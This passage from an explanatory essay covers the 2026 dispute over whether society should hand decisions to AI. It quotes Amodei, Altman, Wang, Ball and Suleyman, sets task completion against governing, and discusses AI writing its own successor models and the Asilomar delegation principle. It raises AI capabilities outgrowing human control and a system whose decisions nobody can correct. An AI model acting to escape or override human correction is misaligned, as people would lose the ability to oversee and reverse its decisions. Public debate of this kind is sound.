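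She summarised their reasoning with the example of driverless cars. People should drive much less once statistics show that such cars are safer than human drivers. By the same logic, it would be irrational or even unethical to stop AI from curing diseases or preventing disasters once it can demonstrably do so better than anyone. Critics told her that this is a slippery slope towards giving up free will.

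Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei expects that people will often want to "stay in charge", even where AI would make better decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

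Rival executives publicly supported human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

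Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will increasingly run companies and governments. In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) presents the argument as his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. His distinction between expecting an outcome and approving of it is useful because an employee who predicts that people will lose control may be warning against it.

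Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks it is clearly desirable in many cases for AI to complete a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

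Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report. Amodei had pointed to essays and interviews in which he called for democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his previous remarks on the topic.

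Castro observes that the stated positions on governing society are close. The harder disagreement is about where a task ends and governing begins. Poland's job centres used software for the task of sorting unemployed people into three profiles, but the result determined who received public help. An agent that fills one shift completes a task, but one that plans every shift for 500 people and can't be overruled comes close to governing their working lives. Both the number of people affected and their ability to get the decision changed matter.

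Writing software is an especially difficult case because the software may be the next AI model. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September, according to The Straits Times. Amodei warned that if AI builds new generations of models with too little supervision, their capabilities could grow faster than people can control or adapt to. He said it may make sense to limit this use of AI. So his distinction between governing and completing a task does not settle every case, even for him.

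The driverless-car argument also supports less than its proponents want. California can let Waymo's software drive on city streets because the state keeps the power to withdraw permission, as it did on the freeways. Good crash statistics are a reason to let software drive, but not to let it decide whether the permit should continue. A superintelligent system might make that decision better than people too, but if it made a mistake, nobody would have the authority to correct it.

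AI researchers and company leaders were already considering this question in January 2017, when they met at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the conference, published 23 principles. One of them reads: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", in order to achieve objectives that humans have chosen. This principle permits delegation, so both Amodei and Altman could accept it.

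The principle does not specify which humans should choose. At the warehouse, management would normally decide what the agent may do, and Ana would live with the result. For the most advanced systems, OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits, while Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future. The principle also does not specify whether people must be able to change their minds. If one generation chose to hand over authority for good, the next generation would have no choice.
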